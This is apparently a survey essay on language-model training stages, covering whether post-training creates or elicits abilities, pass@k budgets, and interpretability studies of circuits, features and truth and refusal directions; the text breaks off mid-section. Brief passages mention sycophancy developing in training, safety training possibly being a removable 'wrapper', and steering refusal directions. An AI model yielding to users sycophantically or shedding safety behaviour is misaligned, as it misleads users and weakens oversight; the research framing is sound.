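# Where language models' mechanisms form in training, and whether post-training widens or narrows generalisation

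## Training stages, mechanisms and what counts as new

A language model is a computer program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and it produces text by repeating this prediction one token at a time (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The predictions depend on the model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set in stages. During pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then uses example answers, preferences and rewards to turn the text predictor into a system that answers questions, declines some requests and works through mathematics.

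Researchers disagree about in which training stage the internal computations behind a behaviour form, and about whether post-training extends or restricts generalisation, meaning what a model does beyond its training examples. The answers would help a developer whose model lacks a skill decide whether to change the pretraining text or the rewards. They would also help someone testing a model for dangerous abilities judge whether a little more training, or a few thousand more attempts, could bring out something the tests missed.

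### One prompt through the pipeline

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publishes its training data, which most developers keep private. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage of building a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. They also released the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. We can use their recipe to follow a single prompt through the pipeline: "A train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?"

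Pretraining for Olmo 3 ran over up to 5.9 trillion tokens. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The pretrained model treats the train question as the opening of a document. It may continue with "16:15", but it may just as easily continue with four multiple-choice options or another exercise about a bus, because pages containing such questions often continue that way.

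Mid-training keeps the pretraining objective but changes the text. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places it between large-scale pretraining and task-specific post-training in both purpose and compute. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and question answering. The developers included instructions and "thinking traces" (written-out reasoning that precedes an answer) to prepare the model for post-training. A model that has not yet been post-trained is called a base model. A base model that answers the train question neatly may have learned to do so mainly from instruction-style text in mid-training, rather than from the open web.

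Post-training proper usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For the train question, an example might read "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so the train arrives at 16:15." Training raises the probability of those words after that prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Both answers may give the right time, one in two lines and the other after a page of digression.

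Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without example answers. The model writes several attempts, perhaps eight. An automatic checker extracts the final time from each and gives a reward of 1 for "16:15" and 0 for anything else. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more probable. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that this reward carries little information, because it arrives only at the end and doesn't show which step of the reasoning deserved it. Common RLVR algorithms, such as GRPO, score each attempt against the others in its group. If all eight fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward.

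Pretraining and mid-training the 32-billion-weight model together took about 47 days. Post-training took about 9 days, including repeated runs with different settings. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which lets researchers study the effects of rewards separately from those of demonstrations.

### Looking inside the model

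Behaviour alone is rarely enough to tell where an ability came from, because two models can give the same answer by different means. One might convert 95 minutes into hours and add, while another might reproduce the answer to a near-identical exercise in its training text. The mechanism of a behaviour is the internal computation that produces it. Researchers study mechanisms using the model's internal states, which are lists of numbers, often thousands long, that each layer computes at each token.

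A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation. A standard example uses two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. The early head records, at each token, which token came before it. The later one, called the induction head, uses those records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. After "Ada Quill" has appeared once, a second "Ada" therefore makes "Quill" likely. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed this circuit through the public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of small open models. In four of five series, the rise of the early head predicted the copying ability sooner than even the best-chosen threshold on overall prediction error. One small model partly lost the circuit late in pretraining, when its induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36. Mechanisms can therefore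 weaken after they form, which a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints would miss.

Other mechanisms can be described geometrically, as directions. Each internal state of a model can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property varies, such as whether a request is harmful. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by moving its state along such a line. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies that trace the effects of safety training to a small number of directions, and others that trace them to localised circuits.

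Researchers test what a state contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the state, such as the arrival hour in the train question. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, note that a transformer's internal states in principle preserve everything about the input, so a probe's success is informative only if it reflects how easily the information can be extracted. It also doesn't show that the model uses that information. The step that turns represented information into an answer is called the readout, and it can fail even when the information is present, so a model may represent 16:15 and still write 15:35. The full title of *Represented but misread* (2026) states that post-training changes how models read out what they represent.

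Activation patching tests whether an internal state causally affects a model's answer. Researchers run the model once on the train question and once on a copy in which the train leaves at 13:40. They then insert an internal state from the second run at the same place in the first and check whether the answer changes from 16:15 to 15:15. If it does, that state carries the departure time to the answer. Researchers can also transplant states from a post-trained model into its base model and check whether the base model then shows the new behaviour.

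Applying any of these tests to a sequence of checkpoints gives a date for whatever the test detects. *Logic Before Language* (2026) credits the dense checkpoint suites of Pythia and OLMo (the earlier spelling of Olmo) with making such studies of pretraining possible. *Represented but misread* extends them to post-training, using checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from before SFT and after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. These dates depend on the test used. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) examined when OLMo 2 7B acquired the capacity to answer in languages with their own non-Latin scripts. An add-on that could only contribute a learned constant brought out such answers at 105 billion tokens of pretraining but not at 9 billion, while a somewhat more flexible add-on produced nearly every script from the early checkpoints onwards. Parts of a single behaviour can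 also develop at different times. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that how often a model gives way to its user develops at a different stage from which questions it gives way on.

### Does post-training select or build?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known version of the view that pretraining builds capabilities and post-training selects among them. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches the model which format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough for that later training. The researchers fine-tuned a model of 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading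 model, in 43% of comparisons. The judges chose the answer they preferred, so the result is evidence about style and helpfulness, where the hypothesis is most plausible anyway.

Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training at the Allen Institute, accepts the core of the idea but rejects the word "superficial". In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, he compares the base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car. Teams start the season with both largely fixed, then gain a lot of speed through aerodynamics and other changes. On this elicitation view, post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours that the base model already has. Lambert's strongest argument is that in mathematics, reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts far surpassed fine-tuning on millions of worked examples. He reasons that so little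 material must be reinforcing something latent. He grants that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. He also counts mid-training as part of post-training, so some of his apparent disagreement with other authors is about where post-training begins.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at failures. If a model's retrieval and reasoning skills are weak after pretraining, fine-tuning all the weights repairs them only if it runs for about as long as pretraining did, which amounts to more pretraining. The paper recommends adding simple multi-step examples to the pretraining text early.

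To make the hypothesis exact, Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task, for a given model and target score, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or small changes to the weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model reduces the program needed for many tasks from very long to short. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%.

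Their comparison across training stages is more informative. With random weights, the best score they got from the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 was 1.1%. With pretrained weights it was 67.6%, but reaching that score took a program of about five million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about ten thousand bits barely improved the score. So pretraining made the high performance possible, and post-training shortened the program needed to reach it. The lengths are upper bounds, since nobody can prove that no shorter program exists. The post-training data also included GSM8K's own training problems, so part of the shortening may come from training on them.

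Critics of the hypothesis have focused on tasks where style matters little. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave base models only the part of post-training that a change to the final output layer can capture. That was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but it left a clear gap in mathematics and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that latent knowledge need not be limited to what one output layer can reach. The reply is fair, but it extends the hypothesis well beyond a claim about formats.

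The opposing view is that post-training, and especially reinforcement learning, builds new procedures, because a model that practises and gets feedback can find sequences of steps that no demonstration contained. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, which studies models that use a search tool. Some questions need two searches, the second built from the result of the first. To name the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model must first find out who the director is. They trained one copy of a model by SFT on expert demonstrations and another by reinforcement learning, using the same 200 questions. On 100 new two-step questions, the starting model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts, the reinforcement-learning copy 81 and the SFT copy 73. On mathematics, which the training did not include, the starting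 model and the reinforcement-learning copy each solved 84.

The reinforcement-learning copy gained five questions over the starting model and lost one, which is weak evidence of improvement. The contrast with SFT is stronger, with nine questions that only the reinforcement-learning copy solved and one that only the SFT copy solved. But the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already gone through post-training, so the experiment does not measure the change from a base model. When Zhai and colleagues looked for the source of the gain, they found that reinforcement learning had shifted probability among the model's existing strategies, towards those that made better use of search results. Building new capabilities and reweighting existing strategies may therefore be less opposed than they are often made out to be.

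### Attempts, budgets and reweighting

The usual measure in this debate is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 5% chance of solving it in one attempt (pass@1) and about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, and pass@k at large k comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve the problem at all. The main dispute over competition mathematics is whether reinforcement learning improves pass@k at large k as well as pass@1.

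The measure allows a working distinction between elicitation and creation. Post-training elicits a behaviour when it makes likely something the base model could already produce within a practical number of attempts. If the base model could not produce the behaviour within that number but the post-trained model can, post-training has created it.

A stricter test might seem cleaner: call a behaviour new only if the base model could never have produced it. The trouble lies in the softmax, the function that converts a model's scores into probabilities. It never outputs exactly zero. Every finite string that the generation rules permit therefore has some probability, and even a network with random weights has a minute chance of writing "16:15". By this test post-training has never created anything. Zhai and colleagues' formal definition has the same weakness, since it places a problem within a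 model's boundary if the model would ever solve it under unlimited sampling; their experiment used 64 attempts, which is what makes the result informative. (Some sampling settings do cut off improbable tokens altogether, but those zeros come from the settings and can vanish when someone changes them.)

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counts a question as accessible only when the probability of a correct answer exceeds a small threshold, and notes that successes much rarer than one in n seldom turn up in n samples. Similarly, *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's "accessible support" as the behaviours it can practically produce with finite budgets for sampling, search and training. The paper compares these behaviours to a landscape, in which those in basins appear under ordinary sampling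 and those in the tails appear only with many samples. Others lie behind barriers because they require a chain of individually improbable steps, and reaching them takes search, tools or rewards for intermediate progress.

Any verdict has to state the budget used. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) compared a base model of 7 billion weights with its reinforcement-learning counterpart under 24 sampling settings and five increasing budgets. The base model did at least as well in 0, 0, 0, 2 and then 13 of the 24 settings as the budget grew. Yang (2026) stresses in *What Outcome RL Buys* that the budget includes a limit on the length of each attempt as well as the number of attempts, and that a model that runs out of tokens fails whatever it might have gone on to write.

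Li and Liu's more surprising point concerns how much reweighting can achieve. Reinforcement learning for language models often maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible distribution under this objective is

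new probability(y | x) = base probability(y | x) × exp(reward(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. A small β means a weak penalty and a large factor.

Suppose the correct answer to a hard problem has a base probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while every other answer earns 0. The base model has about a 0.1% chance of producing the correct answer in 1,024 attempts. With β at 0.1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, and the new probability is about 2%. Halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to e^20, or about 485 million, and the new probability to more than 99%. The new probability is 50% when β is about 0.072.

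Even in the 2% case, a pass@k test would be misleading. Within 1,024 attempts, the trained model would almost surely solve the problem and the base model almost surely would not, so an evaluator who ran that many attempts would report creation. But the formula only multiplies probabilities that were already there, and an evaluator who could run several million attempts would call the same change elicitation. Neither label establishes whether the internal mechanism is new.

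The formula describes the best solution to the objective, but training may not find it. The formula takes the reward of every possible answer as given, whereas training learns from the answers the model happens to sample, and a one-in-a-million answer would need about a million attempts to appear once. Qu (2026) demonstrates this problem in *Primitives and Paths* with three small models that learned two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the string and adding three to its first digit (modulo ten). Each model performed either operation almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, two of the models still scored zero. The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48% at the first attempt because, according to its logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning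 began. When the models were first given 100 worked combinations, all three improved. Reinforcement learning then raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 6% to 45% with one attempt per problem and from 18% to 48% with 64.

These are toy tasks, but they make the disagreement between selectors and builders look smaller. Having the parts of a solution was not enough, and reward began to work only once complete solutions appeared at least occasionally. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports a similar dependence in models of 100 million weights pretrained on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations. On problems inside that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but did not change pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 on those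 problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. Successes just beyond the pretraining range apparently made longer solutions reachable, an effect that the formula for a single prompt leaves out.

### Four senses of generalisation

"Generalisation" has several meanings in this literature, and mixing them up causes much confusion. Reach is the set of problems a model can solve within a given budget. Transfer is its performance on unfamiliar tasks. Zhang and colleagues test the two separately, using longer problems for reach and familiar problems in new settings, such as a school instead of a zoo, for transfer. In their models, reinforcement learning extended skills to a new setting when that setting had made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it had made up 0.1% or less.

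Spread is how far a trained behaviour appears outside the setting where it was trained. Unlike transfer, it concerns behaviour more than ability, and it may be unwelcome. For example, a model trained to answer timetable questions curtly might also be curt with a grieving user. One explanation for the more alarming cases, the persona selection model, is that training selects a character which then acts in every setting. Variety is the range of answers a model gives to the same prompt.

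A stage of training can widen one of these and narrow another. One reason is that the probabilities of all answers to a prompt sum to one, so any probability that training adds to some answers must come from others, including correct answers that were already rare. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 96.5% of a sample of 200 problems and the trained model solved 95.0%, so reach barely changed. But the average number of distinct solution paths per problem fell from 159 to 25.

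Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems it solves given many attempts. Wu and colleagues report that on puzzles asking for the total number of legs in a group of animals, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 4% to 28%. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the starting model solved 40% of the puzzles and the trained model solved 30%.

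A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so adjusting them for one prompt also changes its responses to others, including prompts it was never trained on. This makes transfer possible, but it also lets unwanted behaviour spread.

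## Keeping track of objects in a text

Training a language model on arithmetic can make it better at keeping track of which object is in which box. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used this odd case of transfer to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model. They concluded that it strengthens a mechanism the base model already has, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite them for that view. The experiment is old, since its base model, Llama-7B, dates from 2023, but few results in this debate include such a complete account of the mechanism.

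This skill is called entity tracking. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". Nothing moves between boxes. The correct next token is "apple", and a random choice among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The object comes before the box in the list but after it in the final sentence, so the model can't answer by finding a matching phrase and copying what came after it.

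The researchers compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations shared by chatbot users. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on the same synthetic arithmetic problems, but Goat-7B's training adjusted only a small set of added weights, while FLoat-7B's adjusted all the model's weights. Llama-7B answered 66% of the box questions correctly, Vicuna-7B 67%, and each of the arithmetic models 82%.

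### How the model finds the apple

To find the circuit, Prakash and colleagues used path patching, a refinement of activation patching that replaces only the signal passing from one component to another. The replacement signal came from a run on a prompt with different boxes and objects. If it made "apple" much less likely, the path mattered. The researchers began with the heads that directly affect the output and worked backwards. They collected 90 heads, dropped those that contributed little, and kept 72 of the model's 1,024. (A few heads work at more than one place in the text and count more than once.)

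The 72 heads form four groups, which pass information along in this order:

1. Five "structure reader" heads work at the first mention of F, in "The apple is in Box F", and collect information about that part of the text.
2. Twenty "position detector" heads work at the second F, in the question. They use what the structure readers collected to represent where in the list the right object stands.
3. Seven "position transmitter" heads carry that position to the last token, "the", where the model has to produce its answer.
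4. Forty "value fetcher" heads, also at the last token, use the position to attend to "apple" in the list and copy it into the answer.

So the middle of the circuit carries something like "the first object in the list", rather than the word "apple" or the letter F. The researchers tested this with pairs of prompts. In one pair, the correct answer to the first prompt was the third object in a list of a book, a cup and a computer, and the correct answer to the second was the first object in a list of a document, a pot and a cross. The researchers copied the outputs of selected heads from the first prompt into the second. If those heads carry a position, the answer should change to "cross", the third object in the second list. Most of the detectors and transmitters had this effect, while the value fetchers carried the object itself. It remained unclear what the structure readers compute, and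 the researchers named them after the tokens they attend to.

### The same circuit after fine-tuning

The paper's conclusion rests on the next test, in which Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average value and measured how well the rest of the model performed. They did not replace the outputs of the MLP layers, which process information at each position without moving it between positions. They later repeated the circuit search in Goat-7B and ran the resulting circuit in all four models too.

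| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Llama-7B's circuit alone | Goat-7B's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% | 79% |

Llama-7B's circuit kept at least 88% of each tuned model's performance, while random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. Each group of heads also had the same role in the tuned models as in the base model.

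To find out which step had improved, the researchers introduced cross-model activation patching. They used it to copy the outputs of one group of heads at a time from one model into another reading the same prompt. Inserting Goat-7B's value-fetcher outputs into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B's accuracy to Goat-7B's level. Inserting the position-transmitter outputs gave a smaller but substantial gain. The tuned models thus had better positional information and a better representation of the object, both in a form the base model could still use.

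The transmitter result is more informative than the value fetcher result. The value fetchers are the last step and their output is close to the answer, so transplanting it also carries over any improvements from earlier steps. In the transmitter test, Llama-7B's own fetchers had to use the transplanted position.

Looking for the base model's circuit in a tuned model can't reveal anything that fine-tuning added. Goat-7B gained 16 points, but only 7 of them appear when the original circuit runs alone. Goat-7B's own circuit has 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72. The additional heads do the same jobs as the old ones, but Prakash and colleagues describe them as inserted by fine-tuning.

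That description may be too strong. Path patching has no natural cut-off for how many heads to include, and the researchers kept 200 heads before pruning in Goat-7B but only 90 in Llama-7B, so part of the difference in circuit size comes from their choice. Llama-7B's circuit was also incomplete. Without the structure readers, the whole model still scored 58% while the circuit scored 46%, so heads outside the circuit contributed.

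The most striking number is the 77% in the last column. Goat-7B's circuit, run with Llama-7B's original weights, beat the whole of Llama-7B by 11 points. About two-thirds of the improvement from fine-tuning was therefore available without changing a single weight, by silencing other heads. The researchers suspect that some of those heads work against the correct answer. This supports their conclusion better than the 72-head test does, because heads that looked new in Goat-7B turn out to have been useful in Llama-7B already. (It took the tuned model to show which heads to keep, though.)

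### Wrappers around old abilities

A few months earlier, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, had reached a similar view using artificial tasks, where they knew exactly what the model could do before fine-tuning. In one, they used Tracr, a tool that compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights, to build a model that counts one letter in a string, say "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the training data, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by the same amount. The model could get all of these examples right by counting the a's as before and adding a constant, but this fails once the two counts vary independently.

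Jain and colleagues call such a small transformation on top of an existing ability a wrapper. They found that models usually learned a wrapper during fine-tuning when they already had a relevant ability. The old ability was still in the model. Removing a few weights or neurons made it reappear, as did a little further training on the original data, and a linear probe could still recover the old answer from the internal states. Results were similar for models that had learned to count from examples and for small language models trained on children's stories. These results raise the worry that safety training may also add a wrapper, which a developer could accidentally remove while fine-tuning for something else.

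The finding comes from fine-tuning with learning rates (the size of each weight adjustment) typically ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining, which favours small changes. It also depends on the researchers' definition of an ability, which requires only that a linear readout at some layer gives the right output, so a model can "possess" an ability that it never displays.

### Same parts or same procedure?

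The strongest challenge to the idea that circuits are stable comes from tracking them during fine-tuning. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B directly on tasks such as arithmetic, sentiment classification and choosing the right pronoun. At each step they estimated the causal effect of every connection between components and summed the absolute changes since the start of fine-tuning. The circuits changed a great deal, even on the pronoun task, where accuracy was above 85% beforehand. Connections involving attention changed far more than those involving MLPs, and the box circuit consists entirely of attention heads.

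This doesn't quite contradict the 2024 result. Chen and colleagues measured which parts matter, and a procedure can stay the same while the parts that carry it out change, as with Goat-7B's additional fetchers and transmitters. They also trained on the task they examined, whereas Goat-7B was trained on arithmetic. Some of the change they measured may be noise, because circuits estimated from two random samples of the same data agreed less well for attention than for MLPs. Still, "the same mechanism" is a weaker claim if it refers only to the procedure. Whether the mechanism stays the same may also depend on the kind of training, since researchers have reported new attention heads in reasoning models but amplified existing ones in models that yield to a user's opinion.

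If the parts move, it would be useful to know where they will go. Three of the same researchers, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to predict the important components of a fine-tuned model before fine-tuning it. They first run a tiny trial, with 1% of the training examples and 1% of the normal learning rate. The resulting change in the weights, Δθ, is too small to teach the task but indicates the direction in which training will go. They then extrapolate K times as far in that direction:

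effect after tuning ≈ effect now + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ.

Here θ is the base model's weights, and S is how quickly a component's causal effect changes as the weights change. The formula averages this rate at the start and the projected end, then multiplies the average by the distance between them. Nobody knows in advance how far training will go, so the researchers average over ten values of K. Values up to 10 worked best for tasks that Mistral-7B could already do fairly well, and values from 10 to 80 worked best for tasks on which it started near zero. This fits the idea that fine-tuning has less to change when an ability already exists.

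On four tasks, the base model's 50 most important components included only 18% to 26% of the fully tuned model's top 50. The prediction included more, but still only 28% to 36%. These low overlaps probably overstate the change, because the researchers estimated that the top ten components accounted for nearly 90% of the total effect, and most of the other forty hardly matter.

The prediction worked better as a guide to which weights to train. When the researchers updated only a fifth of the weights on arithmetic problems, accuracy reached 99% with the predicted ranking, 56% with a ranking from the base model and 44% with a random choice. But a ranking from the model after the tiny trial, with no extrapolation, gave 87%. The tasks had one-token answers, so it is unclear whether these results carry over to training on long responses.

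### Features that only seemed new

The opposite mistake is to treat a mechanism that already existed as new. A crosscoder compares two models by describing their internal states with a shared dictionary of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A feature has a single activation strength for each piece of text and a separate direction for each model. If its direction in the base model shrinks to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, found many such features, which suggested that chat training had created them.

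Most of the apparent chat-only features were artefacts, according to Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and traced the problem to the loss that trains the crosscoder, which penalises each feature by its activation multiplied by the summed lengths of its base and chat directions. When a concept is weaker in the base model, this penalty can shrink its base direction to zero. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature without increasing the penalty. The researchers found such pairs with identical directions.

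They checked each supposedly chat-only feature by rescaling it and measuring how well it reconstructed the base model's states. A feature that is really absent from the base model should be almost useless for this. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed the check. A different training rule, which keeps only the most active features and drops the penalty on length, largely solved the problem.

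Some features did pass, including one that responds when a user states something false and another that responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and about a quarter as strongly to "When are people scared?" They also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues ranked the improved crosscoder's features by how specific they were to the chat model, added the top and bottom halves separately to the base model's states, and ran the results through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first nine tokens they examined in each answer, adding the more specific half removed 50% of the difference from the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the less specific half.

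Chat training therefore made a real change to the model, but it may not have changed which concepts the model has. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. We would expect the second if post-training mostly redirects what is already there.

### Changing the training objective

In all these comparisons the model still writes from left to right, which may be why many of the old mechanisms remain useful. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied a harder case, the masked diffusion model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Developers can make one by retraining an ordinary, or autoregressive, model. The researchers compared two such conversions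 with their originals, Dream with Qwen2.5-7B and DiffuLLaMA with LLaMA-2-7B.

They chose two "causal" tasks, which a model can solve from the preceding text, and two "global" tasks, whose answers must satisfy constraints across the whole sequence. The causal tasks were naming the person who receives something in a short story and giving a year later than one already mentioned. The global tasks were Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, and filling in a missing phrase. For each model and task, the researchers kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects. The table shows roughly how many of these connections the original and converted models share, calculated from the published overlap scores, and the average layer at which the important computation takes place.

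| Task | Shared connections, Qwen / LLaMA | Average layer, Qwen to Dream | Average layer, LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient (causal) | 320 / 160 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Later year (causal) | 450 / 100 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown (global) | 16 / 60 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Missing phrase (global) | 370 / 35 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

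On the recipient task, much of the old circuit survived in Dream. The shared connections were a minority, but removing them cut accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of other connections left it at 92%. On Countdown, the computation moved from the middle of the network to its first few layers. Disabling the early components the analysis had identified lowered the converted model's accuracy by 56 points, while control removals lowered it by about 2. Kong and colleagues suggest that conversion preserves old mechanisms where they suit the new way of generating text and reorganises them where they don't. Accuracy fits this pattern, since both converted models improved on the global tasks and got somewhat worse on the causal ones.

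The division between tasks is clearer for depth than for connections. Dream shares more connections with the model it was converted from on the missing-phrase task, which supposedly required reorganisation, than on the recipient task. The circuits also come only from examples that both models solved, about a fifth of the Countdown problems. This excludes the problems that only the converted model could solve, where a new mechanism would matter most. Finally, conversion changed the objective, the training data and the way of generating text together, so the experiment doesn't show which change moved the computation. It does show that further training can substantially reorganise a pretrained model's circuits, which the box experiment alone gave no reason to expect.

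## Judging truth and refusing requests

Ordinary post-training, which keeps the model writing from left to right, seems to change some mechanisms much more than others, even within one model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined where a model stores facts, how it represents truth, how it refuses requests and what controls its confidence. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, comparing each base model with an SFT-only version and with the developer's fully post-trained "Instruct" version.

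For facts, they used activation patching on pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They inserted a state from the true statement while the model processed the false one, and measured how far this moved its answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token gave a map of where the model holds the fact. In the Llama family, the maps of the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets, though the researchers had first set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which hides small differences. States from the base model almost always worked when inserted into the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training had apparently kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones in the same places.

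To find a direction for truth, the researchers subtracted the average internal state on false statements from the average on true ones. When they used the base model's direction to probe the Instruct model on six datasets, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of the Instruct model's own direction, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also flipped the Instruct model's answers about as well as using the Instruct model's own.

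Changes in entropy neurons don't explain why post-trained models are often overconfident. These last-layer neurons make all the model's predictions sharper or flatter without changing which token ranks first. The ten strongest candidates were largely the same neurons before and after post-training, with similar weights. Du and colleagues don't know what causes the overconfidence instead.

Refusal was the exception. Du and colleagues computed its direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests, and found that the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity to those of the SFT and Instruct models. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that agree and 0 for two at right angles. They also added each direction to a model's states while it read 100 harmless requests. The Instruct model refused all 100 with its own direction but only 8 with the base model's, while the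 SFT model refused 85 with the base model's. Du and colleagues conclude, partly from a separate test with harmful requests, that the base direction transfers poorly, but the SFT model's 85 refusals suggest that the direction remained more usable after SFT than their summary implies.

### Information the answers don't use

A preserved direction for truth doesn't guarantee truthful answers, because the model still has to use that direction when it answers. In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam measured representation and readout separately in six base models of 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts, which included 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. For each text, Laubrock compared what a probe could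 extract from the model's internal states with the model's answer, measured as its relative preference for the word "AI" over "human".

The study scores both with d′ ("d prime"), a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory. Psychologists use it to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of favouring one answer. Here

d′ = √2 × z(A),

where A is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts that chance into standard deviations on a bell curve. If A is 50%, d′ is 0. If A is 76%, d′ is about 1, and if A is 24%, d′ is about −1. A model that answers "human" every time can still have a high d′, provided it leans towards "human" less strongly on the AI texts. A negative d′ therefore can't come from a habit of favouring one answer. It means that the model's preferences run the wrong way.

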